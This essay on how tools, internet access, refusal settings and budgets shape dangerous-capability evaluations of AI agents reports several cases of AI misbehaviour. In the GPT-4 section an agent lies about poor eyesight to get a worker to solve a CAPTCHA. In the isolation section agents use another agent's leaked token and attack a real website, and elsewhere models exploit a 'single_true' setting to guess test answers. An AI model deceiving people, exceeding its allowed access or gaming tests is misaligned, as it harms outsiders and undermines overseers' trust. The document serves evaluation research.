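A low estimate for a long chain is reassuring only if the agent had the tools a real attacker would give it. The tools should match the threat being tested. A test about a lone amateur should include what an amateur could buy or download, and a test about an AI system that spreads by itself should leave out human accomplices. Testers also decide whether the agent can use the internet, how far to reduce its refusals and how large a budget to allow.

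### Two early tests of GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the safety report for that model, describes an early example of a danger that came from combining tools. One of OpenAI's outside testers connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a web search and several chemistry tools, including one that checked whether suppliers sold a given compound. Using the tools in sequence, GPT-4 found substitutes for a known compound that were available to buy. The example used a leukaemia drug, but someone looking for a dangerous substance could try the same steps. The tester showed that the combination worked, but to measure how much GPT-4 contributed, someone would also have had to use the tools without it.

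The card also describes a test of GPT-4 as an autonomous agent, run by the Alignment Research Center team that later became METR. The team put the model in a loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and become harder to stop. The team had no good browser tool, so a researcher followed the model's instructions to open pages, click and type.

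In one task, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. None of its tools could solve one, but it had a little money and could hire a person through the odd-job site TaskRabbit. With some help from the researcher, it asked a worker there to solve the puzzle, and claimed to have poor eyesight.

The group concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources, but these were early versions that it could not train for the task. METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) then tested four agents on twelve tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

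### Cyber

Anyone who wants to break into a network already has a computer, free hacking software and an internet connection. Cyber evaluations therefore usually give the agent a command line, and evaluators differ mainly on how much internet access to allow.

For a test that began on 25 July 2026, AISI gave agents live internet access so that they could download their own tools and work more like a human attacker. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect dangerous requests (OpenAI, 2026). By contrast, the security company Irregular meant to keep a set of hacking puzzles off the internet. Agents in both tests acted on real outside systems, in Irregular's case because of a configuration mistake.

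AISI's hardest test is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security than the 32-step company network and no deliberately planted way in. Agents have to find their own chain of attack steps, so the designers can't tell in advance which tools an attack will need. Two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

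GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Thesis9 reports in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9 also notes that the network was undefended and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The test therefore represents an attacker who has bypassed the safeguards and found an undefended network.

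Irregular used real software and hardware in one of its three sets of tests for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on the hard challenges in that set, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest class. On another set of short, well-defined tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22. That count includes any task the model solved at least once, so it isn't comparable to the 39% success rate.

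Safeguard settings can differ even between two releases of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model in two configurations. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. For its successor, Fable 5.2, the benchmark scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* come from runs with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. That setting is right for customers, who want to know what the product will do for them, but a hacking score from such a run could be far below what someone who stole the model's weights could achieve.

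### Biology and chemistry

Many biology tests need no tools because the danger they represent is a model giving good advice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a model's capability as "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help with making a known severe threat, and "Critical" if it helps an expert develop a dangerous new one or completes the whole engineering process without human intervention.

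For the High level, OpenAI asks questions about laboratory work, especially practical problems that textbooks leave out. Its released models often refuse such questions, so it also reports a score that counts every refusal as a success. On 60 multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.3%. Counting refusals as successes raised its score to 54, or 90%. OpenAI's threshold is 80%, so whether the model reaches it depends on how it would have answered the 16 questions it refused.

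To reach 80%, the model would have needed to answer 10 of those 16 questions correctly. Guessing among the four options would have got it about four, and doing as well as it did on the 44 questions it answered would have got it about 14. It was probably above the threshold, though possibly not at 90%. This adjustment is easy to make and errs on the side of caution, but it makes models harder to compare. If a newer model refuses more often, its adjusted score can rise even if its knowledge hasn't changed. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in reported scores mostly to this effect.

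The tests for the Critical level involve more tools. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will assemble, using 5,000 labelled examples, a container for running Python, and web search. In another, it forecasts mutations with Python, standard analysis software and several specialised biology models. GPT-6 Astra stayed below OpenAI's provisional thresholds on all four current tests of this kind. On the virus-shell test, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, while a simple baseline built on a protein model scored 0.288.

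OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of the model, which did slightly better than the released model on two of the three newest tests and slightly worse on the third. Refusals evidently did not keep these scores low. Better tools might still raise them, and OpenAI calls its results a lower bound. None of the four tests connects the model to laboratory equipment, so low scores are better evidence about whether it can design a new threat than about whether it can run a whole process without people.

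SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release at three levels of protection: with every safeguard, with no biological safeguards, and with only the classifiers removed, so that any refusals had to come from the model itself. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with only the classifiers removed rarely refused requests about evading screening, while the fully protected versions always refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. Testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness, because the classifiers masked it.

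Google DeepMind also starts from the threat. For Gemini 3 Pro, it used published literature, case studies and expert surveys to look for situations in which the model could plausibly give attackers significant extra help. It describes the resulting estimates of harm as highly uncertain. That uncertainty affects the choice of tools, since a scenario nobody thinks of will not lead to a test with the tools it requires.

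### Autonomy and AI research

Autonomy tests measure what a model could do with no person directing it. The GPT-4 agent of 2023 used a real website and a real worker, whereas AISI simulates outside services in *RepliBench* where it can. Simulation is safer for other people, but it also led some models to refuse.

A realistic test of AI research ability would need the developer's own tools. A model that speeds up research at OpenAI would work with OpenAI's code, computing clusters and staff, which an outside evaluator can't copy. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the High level of AI self-improvement as an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Tests on a single rented machine can give only limited evidence of whether a model would have that effect.

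The time limit can determine whether AI agents or human experts score higher. METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) gave both the same research engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Reporting only the two-hour result would have misled readers about longer projects. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the point at which experts overtake them has surely moved.

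According to OpenAI's own assessment, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released externally that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. It also counts as High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess the High level from "additional informational assessments". The tool settings in the first group therefore matter most, because a generous setting in an informational test does not affect the classification.

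### The settings side by side

A dash in the table marks a setting missing from the published account of the test. OpenAI wrote that account for AISI's July test and Irregular's puzzles. The account for Zero Energy is the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Test | Tools | Internet | Refusals | Budget | Threat it represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent, 2023 | Code, copies of itself, a researcher acting as browser | Yes | No training to remove them | A little money | A model that spreads by itself |
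| OpenAI, laboratory questions | – | – | Counted as successes | – | A novice with a known biological threat |
| OpenAI, virus-shell prediction | Python, web search | Through search | Helpful-only model where needed | – | An expert with a new threat |
| OpenAI, mutation forecasts | Python, analysis software, biology models | – | Helpful-only model also tested | – | An expert with a new threat |
| AISI, July cyber test | Whatever the agents could download | Open | Classifiers off | – | A hacker with ordinary web access |
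| Irregular, hacking puzzles | – | None intended | Safeguards reduced | – | A hacker facing a simulated target |
| AISI, Zero Energy | – | – | Safeguards off | – | A hacker in a well-secured company network |
| AISI, *RepliBench* | Sandbox with simulated services | Simulated | Some remained | Ten attempts per task | A model that copies itself |

The budget is missing from six of the eight rows. Refusals are the best-documented setting, probably because developers already need separate versions of a model to study them.

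### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined tools it had previously offered in separate products. The agent could operate a browser, research a question across many sites and run code in a terminal with limited network access. It could also read a user's email or files through connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services. Web pages, connectors and a browser are together enough for the three-step data theft that Zhao, Hou and colleagues looked for in published tools.

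OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) put the agent at the High level for biology and chemistry. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it described the decision as a precaution. It did not assign that level for cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

The model's knowledge probably mattered more to this decision than the browser and terminal did. The agent ran on a new OpenAI model, and the company had already warned that its coming models might reach the High level in biology. A few weeks after the decision, OpenAI gave the same level to the reasoning version of GPT-5, which most people used as a chat assistant. Testing the agent's model with and without the tools would show which mattered more.

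The classification also doesn't cover the data theft. OpenAI's framework assigns levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and a leaked mailbox doesn't count as severe harm in any of them. OpenAI handled that danger in the product's design, by restricting the terminal's network access and having the agent ask the user before taking consequential actions. A tool combination can therefore endanger its user without changing the official risk level.

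### What the frameworks and the law require

Developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they test for severe risks. OpenAI's includes tools in its definitions. The Critical level in cybersecurity concerns a model that already has tools, and OpenAI summarises it as what GPT-6 Astra can do "with the right tools and access". In biology, a model can reach the Critical level by completing the whole process after somebody has connected it to tools and equipment. Under the framework, testers should also approximate what the relevant attacker could get out of the model, using its highest settings, the best scaffolds available and a version that hardly ever refuses.

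The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 also required testers to assume that somebody might get round the safeguards or steal the weights, and to consider the scaffolds, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the slightly different aim of making the results also cover the systems that people are likely to build with the model, so its testers try to add suitable scaffolding.

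These two standards can lead testers to grant different tools. Suppose an airline plans to use a model as a booking assistant. Testers who copy the expected use would connect it to a booking system, and might find that it can be tricked into revealing passengers' details. Testers who copy an attacker would give it hacking software and might never connect it to a booking system.

Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to match both the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage and the expected use of the model, including equivalent tools and scaffolds. Signing is a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each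 time a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

A law that holds companies to their own promises depends on how precise those promises are. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A framework that combined the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another's best commitments.

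Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified before. This is a serious gap for tool combinations, which are difficult precisely because people don't foresee them. Many commitments also contained phrases such as "as appropriate". If a company promises "appropriate" scaffolding, an outsider can't easily show that a test with a bare command line broke the promise. The scores measure what companies wrote in 2025, not what they did, and a company could run excellent tests that its framework never mentions. Some frameworks have since changed. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new category of capability level to its framework in April 2026.

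### How much access outside evaluators get

An outside evaluator can choose its own tools but depends on the developer for the model. The European code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
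|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send inputs and see outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: they can examine everything inside the model and train it further | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

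Charnock and colleagues match these to three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. The match is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change over time.

Black-box access gives no view of the model's internals, but it may still include much more than the public gets, such as a helpful-only version, disabled classifiers and the model's written reasoning. An evaluator with this access can run a strong test of tool use. With AL3, it could also train the model to use an unfamiliar tool, which would help tell whether a failure reflects a real limit or a lack of practice.

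An evaluator with little time will also tend to reuse the tools it already has, because connecting a new tool, fixing the faults and repeating the runs can easily take longer than a week. SecureBio had fifteen weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra, from receiving it on 26 October 2026 to delivering the final report on 13 November, and got the updated versions only a week before the end of that period. Fifteen weekdays is less than the twenty business days at the top of the range that Charnock and colleagues describe, but Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

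More access also creates risks for developers. An evaluator might leak trade secrets or the details of a safeguard, and staff have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. Their scheme covers access to the model, information about it and time. It has no separate scale for tools, although the information can include how the developer will deploy the model. So two evaluators could both have AL2 access but run tests with different tools.

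### Isolation and open access

AISI had a sound reason for allowing internet access in July. Human attackers look up error messages, download programs and read about the software they are attacking. An agent in a sealed sandbox can do none of this, so if it fails, evaluators can't tell whether it lacked the skill or only a program that anyone can download. If they wrongly conclude that it lacked the skill, a developer could release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

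The reason to isolate an agent during testing is that the people it might harm never agreed to the test. The danger is greatest in evaluations that need realistic tools, because testers are giving the widest access to a model after switching off refusals and classifiers.

Open internet access can also make scores unreliable, because solutions to many published benchmarks are online. Agents can also affect one another's runs. In AISI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left in public, so its run was no longer independent of the other agent's. Websites also change, which makes it hard for a second team to repeat the test.

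Clear instructions help, but they can't replace technical limits. AISI told its agents which networks they could attack and named some they could not. It didn't tell them how they were allowed to use the internet, and it considers this a possible cause of what happened. Irregular told its agents that they had no internet access, which turned out to be false. One of them then attacked a real website that shared its name with the fictional target, apparently believing the site was part of the exercise.

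OpenAI responded by announcing a review of how it agrees to outside tests, including requests for internet access and lowered safeguards, password handling, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a run. Better monitoring limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. AISI stopped its test within about an hour of noticing the problem, but the test had already been running for three days.

Testers can avoid part of the conflict by using closed copies of real tools and networks. They can put common hacking programs and their manuals on an internal server, so agents can download them without reaching the internet. They can also build a whole company network, as AISI did for Zero Energy, or install real commercial software in a laboratory. Unpublished data solves another part of the problem, because a model with web search cannot look it up. Three of OpenAI's four current tests for Critical biology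 use experimental results that have never appeared online.

A test environment can itself leak information about the answers. OpenAI dropped an older biology test in which models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target. Models weren't supposed to know that each set of five contained just one that would bind. The sandbox blocked web access, but some early versions of the model worked this out from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true".

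A more basic weakness of copies is that they contain only what the testers thought to copy. A simulated internet would not have included a worker like the one who solved GPT-4's CAPTCHA unless somebody had added one. Testers can estimate how much a copy leaves out by running harmless tasks in several settings. Suppose an agent solves 30% of them in a sealed sandbox, 45% with the internal server and 50% with the open internet. The server recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points lost to isolation. The share still missing may be different for dangerous tasks, but this estimate is better than assuming it is zero.

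Testers can also expand an agent's access in stages. If the agent succeeds in every run inside a closed environment, they have shown that it is capable, and more tools would only add risk. If it fails, they can add the internal server, then a short list of approved websites. They need the open internet only if the agent still fails and wrongly concluding that it is incapable would be harmful enough to justify the danger to people outside the test. By then they have transcripts of the earlier failures, which show what the agent tried to download and could not.

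## When the tools change after the test

The company tested its invoice agent with four tools on twenty old sets of invoices. A month later, the office manager connects the agent to the company's bank account. The publisher of the email tool releases an update that lets it attach files. The agent has also saved a script for reading scanned invoices and now uses it in every run. The model is the same, but its tools have changed in three ways, only one of which the company chose. The company can't tell from the twenty successes whether the agent would pay a fake invoice, because the agent had no way to make payments during the test.

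### How fast the tools are changing

For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The collection held about 4,900 tools in January 2025 and grew by an average of more than 400 a day over the next 13 months.

A language model sorted the tools by their direct effect:

- perception tools read data, for example by searching the internet;
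- reasoning tools analyse data or ideas, as a calculator does;
- action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency.

Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time. Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, which Stein used to measure use. Action tools make up only 36% of published tools, so the shift is mainly in what people install.

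General-purpose tools, such as browsers and command lines, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved tools that can act. Experts agreed with the model less often on this label (72%), so the rise is less certain. It still matters for evaluators because an agent with a browser and a command line can already do much of what narrower tools offer.

Agents are also helping to write the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for traces in each project's history, such as a coding agent credited as co-author, and counted any server with at least one. The 62% therefore includes servers that people mostly wrote themselves, but it leaves out servers where the assistance left no trace. The study also doesn't cover tools that an agent writes for one task and never publishes.

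### What the download figures leave out

A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not how often an agent then calls the server's tools. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and those records miss servers that run remotely and most ready-made connectors in chatbots. The figures may therefore be a better guide to what developers are trying out than to what businesses use every day.

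The records also count downloads by server, not by tool, so the study credits each download to every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading and nine for editing, each download counts as one perception use and nine action uses, even if everyone installs it only to read. Some of the rise in action tools could come from the growing popularity of servers that have many of them.

Another problem probably has the opposite effect. Stein recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for the older servers, so downloads from November 2024 are classified by the tools a server offered eleven months later. If servers tended to add action tools in between, the true starting share was below 27% and the rise was steeper. I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, but a shift of 38 points is probably real.

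### Which results carry over

Adding a tool can't reduce what an agent can do in principle, so an agent that succeeded at a task with a small set of tools could still do it after more are added. But if the agent failed with the small set, we can't tell from that whether it could succeed with the larger one.

| Test result | If tools are added | If tools are removed | If a tool is replaced or updated |
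|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Usually carries over | Carries over if the agent can do without them | Uncertain |
| Failure | Does not carry over | Usually carries over | Uncertain |

The word "usually" is there because extra tools can lower measured performance. For the same reason, an agent that failed with many tools may do better with fewer. An update can add some functions and remove others, so evaluators need to compare the versions to know which column applies. Evidence that an agent has a dangerous capability therefore tends to stay valid as tools are added, but evaluators need to retest an agent that appeared safe.

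Testers can still get something out of an old failure. Suppose an agent failed a dangerous task 50 times, which puts its success rate below about 6% with 95% confidence. It then gains a new tool. Until the agent first calls that tool, each run should go as it would have gone before, provided that the tool's description doesn't change the agent's other choices. The success rate can then rise by no more than *u*, the share of runs in which the agent calls the new tool:

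*p*(new) ≤ *p*(old) + *u*.

The ceiling rises from 6% to about 7% if the agent calls a weather service in 1% of runs, but to 46% if it calls a payment tool in 40% of runs, and at 46% the old result is almost useless. Measuring *u* takes much less time than a full test because each run can stop at the first call. The testers have to try to get the agent to use the tool, since an attacker would.

Old transcripts also help evaluators decide which runs to repeat. If 12 of 60 failed runs ended with the agent looking for a way to send email, those 12 are the first to repeat when it gets an email tool. Other runs may also turn out differently, because an agent that knows it has no email may never consider plans that use it.

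### What should trigger another test

In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues recommended auditing every proposed change in a system's affordances. These changes include new or altered interfaces, plugins, scaffolds and guardrails, as well as changes in how widely people use the system. An audit would include a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations, and would be more thorough for systems with greater absolute capabilities or more affordances. They also want developers to release systems in stages and widen access only when the next stage seems safe.

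This works well when somebody proposes the change, but it is harder to apply to a publisher's update or a script the agent wrote for itself, because nobody submits those for approval.

The European Commission's code of practice gives developers several occasions for reassessment:

- They run lighter tests at trigger points, which they choose and justify in their own safety frameworks. The suggested bases include time, training compute, user access and affordances.
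- They do a full assessment when something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples include "access to additional tools", new integrations, more computing power per task, and serious incidents or near misses.
- They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a more capable model is due within a month.

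A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a full assessment must finish the assessment before release. If others make the change, the developer has a reasonable time after finding out to finish it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission's enforcement would begin.

"Materially" is open to wide interpretation. However, each report must also list foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for safety would no longer hold. A developer could list the model getting a tool that can move money, and outsiders could check that condition much more easily.

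Developers' frameworks matter because the code lets developers choose the trigger points. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to covered models released outside the company, and in some cases to internal use when the risk is that a model evades oversight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses Risk Reports and has sections on their timing and on external review. A framework organised by model or by date can still cover new tools, but only if somebody notices that the tools have changed.

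### Whether a connector or a permission counts

A new connector is clearly an additional tool, though it may not be a material one. New permissions are easier to overlook, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent's action space as its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. By that definition, a new permission changes the action space, as a new tool does.

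A trigger for retesting should cover new credentials as well as new tools. In an example from Stein, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code tool with the right access token. An agent that already has the browser or the code tool needs only a credential to reach the Drive, so a trigger that checks only for new tools would miss the change.

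Removing an approval step can matter as much as changing the tools. Claude Code has a setting that lets it skip requests for permission. The tools stay the same, but a person no longer has the chance to stop a harmful call.

A sensible first check is to add the change to the table of needs and yields and rerun the reachability calculation. A weather connector will probably add nothing of interest. Permission to email people outside the company adds one fact, but that may be the last one required for a leak. Even if no new outcome becomes reachable, the change might make an existing route much easier, so it is worth checking how often the agent uses that route.

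### The case against testing every change

With 20 optional connectors, users can choose from more than a million combinations. The European Commission's code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so a team doing one evaluation at a time would finish about twelve a year. Testing a harmless calendar connector takes time away from testing a new model, and tests with realistic tools can themselves endanger outsiders. The code partly accounts for these concerns by calling for effort in proportion to the risk and not requiring developers to repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

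It also reduces some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that would materially increase the risk. The list of differences omits affordances, although a general clause about other grounds for concern should cover them. The omission could mislead a developer, because two versions of a model with very different tools will get the same benchmark scores if the benchmarks don't use those tools.

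Skipping small changes is risky because they add up. Web access, a shared folder and outgoing email might each look minor to a reviewer who considers only the latest addition, but together they let the agent leak the salary figures. The reviewer should therefore compare the current tools with the set that testers last tried, not with last week's set. The six-month update helps because several small changes will have accumulated by then.

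On balance, most tool changes probably don't need a full re-test, but the reachability calculation takes little enough effort to repeat after every change. A full re-test makes sense when that calculation reveals a new route to severe harm, or when the agent often uses a new tool on dangerous tasks.

### What to record for later

Nobody can decide whether an old result still applies without knowing the conditions behind it. At a minimum, an evaluator should record:

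- every tool available, including those the agent never called, with its version and the description the model read;
- the logins, access tokens and permissions the agent had, and which actions needed a person's approval;
- the networks and services it could actually reach;
- the token budget, time limit, number of attempts and any money it could spend;
- the version and settings of the scaffold, and any notes or programs left over from earlier tasks;
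- the version of the model and the safeguards that were on.

The evaluator has to test the network routes, because the settings may be wrong, as they were for Irregular's hacking puzzles. Trying to contact an outside address before and after each run would catch some of these errors.

The European Commission's code covers part of this record. Developers must describe how they ran each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's performance, and include at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs. For at least ten years after release, they must also keep a description of how the model fits into larger systems. These requirements don't mention credentials or network routes by name, so a developer could easily leave them out.

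Software can collect much of the rest. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a framework that takes a task and an agent's configuration, starts a new isolated environment for the run and records the agent's actions at the operating-system level. This record can show which files a script opened and which addresses it contacted, while a log of tool calls may show only that the agent ran the script.

### Evidence from agents in use

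*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, including research papers, benchmarks and engineering notes. Of these, 40 clearly described how the agent acted through tools, and 37 did so for monitoring or traces. But a record that an agent called a service doesn't show who authorised the call or whether anybody checked it first, which limits what evaluators can conclude from logs. For example, if a person approved each payment, a hundred safe payments are poor evidence that the agent would pay safely without approval.

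Deployed agents often have step limits. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. An agent that completes a 100-step attack in a test may be unable to do so in most of these settings until someone raises the limit.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows the danger of relying on the written conditions. After its models reached Hugging Face's systems in July, the company extended its monitoring to most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Monitoring can reveal a route missing from the testers' record, but only after an agent has tried it.

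Monitoring the supply of tools can give evaluators earlier warning. In a trial with Britain's financial authorities, Stein found that the number of public servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Leaving payment tools out of a test was reasonable at the start of that period, but the increase made it much harder to justify. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered a calendar tool in its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Evaluators could have tested a chatbot with calendar access before most users had it.

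The monitoring rules in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) require developers to gather information about a model's affordances after release and use it to decide whether their report needs updating. One suggested method is watching software repositories.

All of this shows that conditions change, but not how often the changes overturn a test result. Developers who monitor tool use could find out by repeating old tests with the tool sets that people now use most. If an agent had failed 40 tasks with the original tools and now solved 6 of them, 15% of the failures would have reversed. To separate the effect of the tools from luck, they would also have to repeat the 40 tasks with the original tools.
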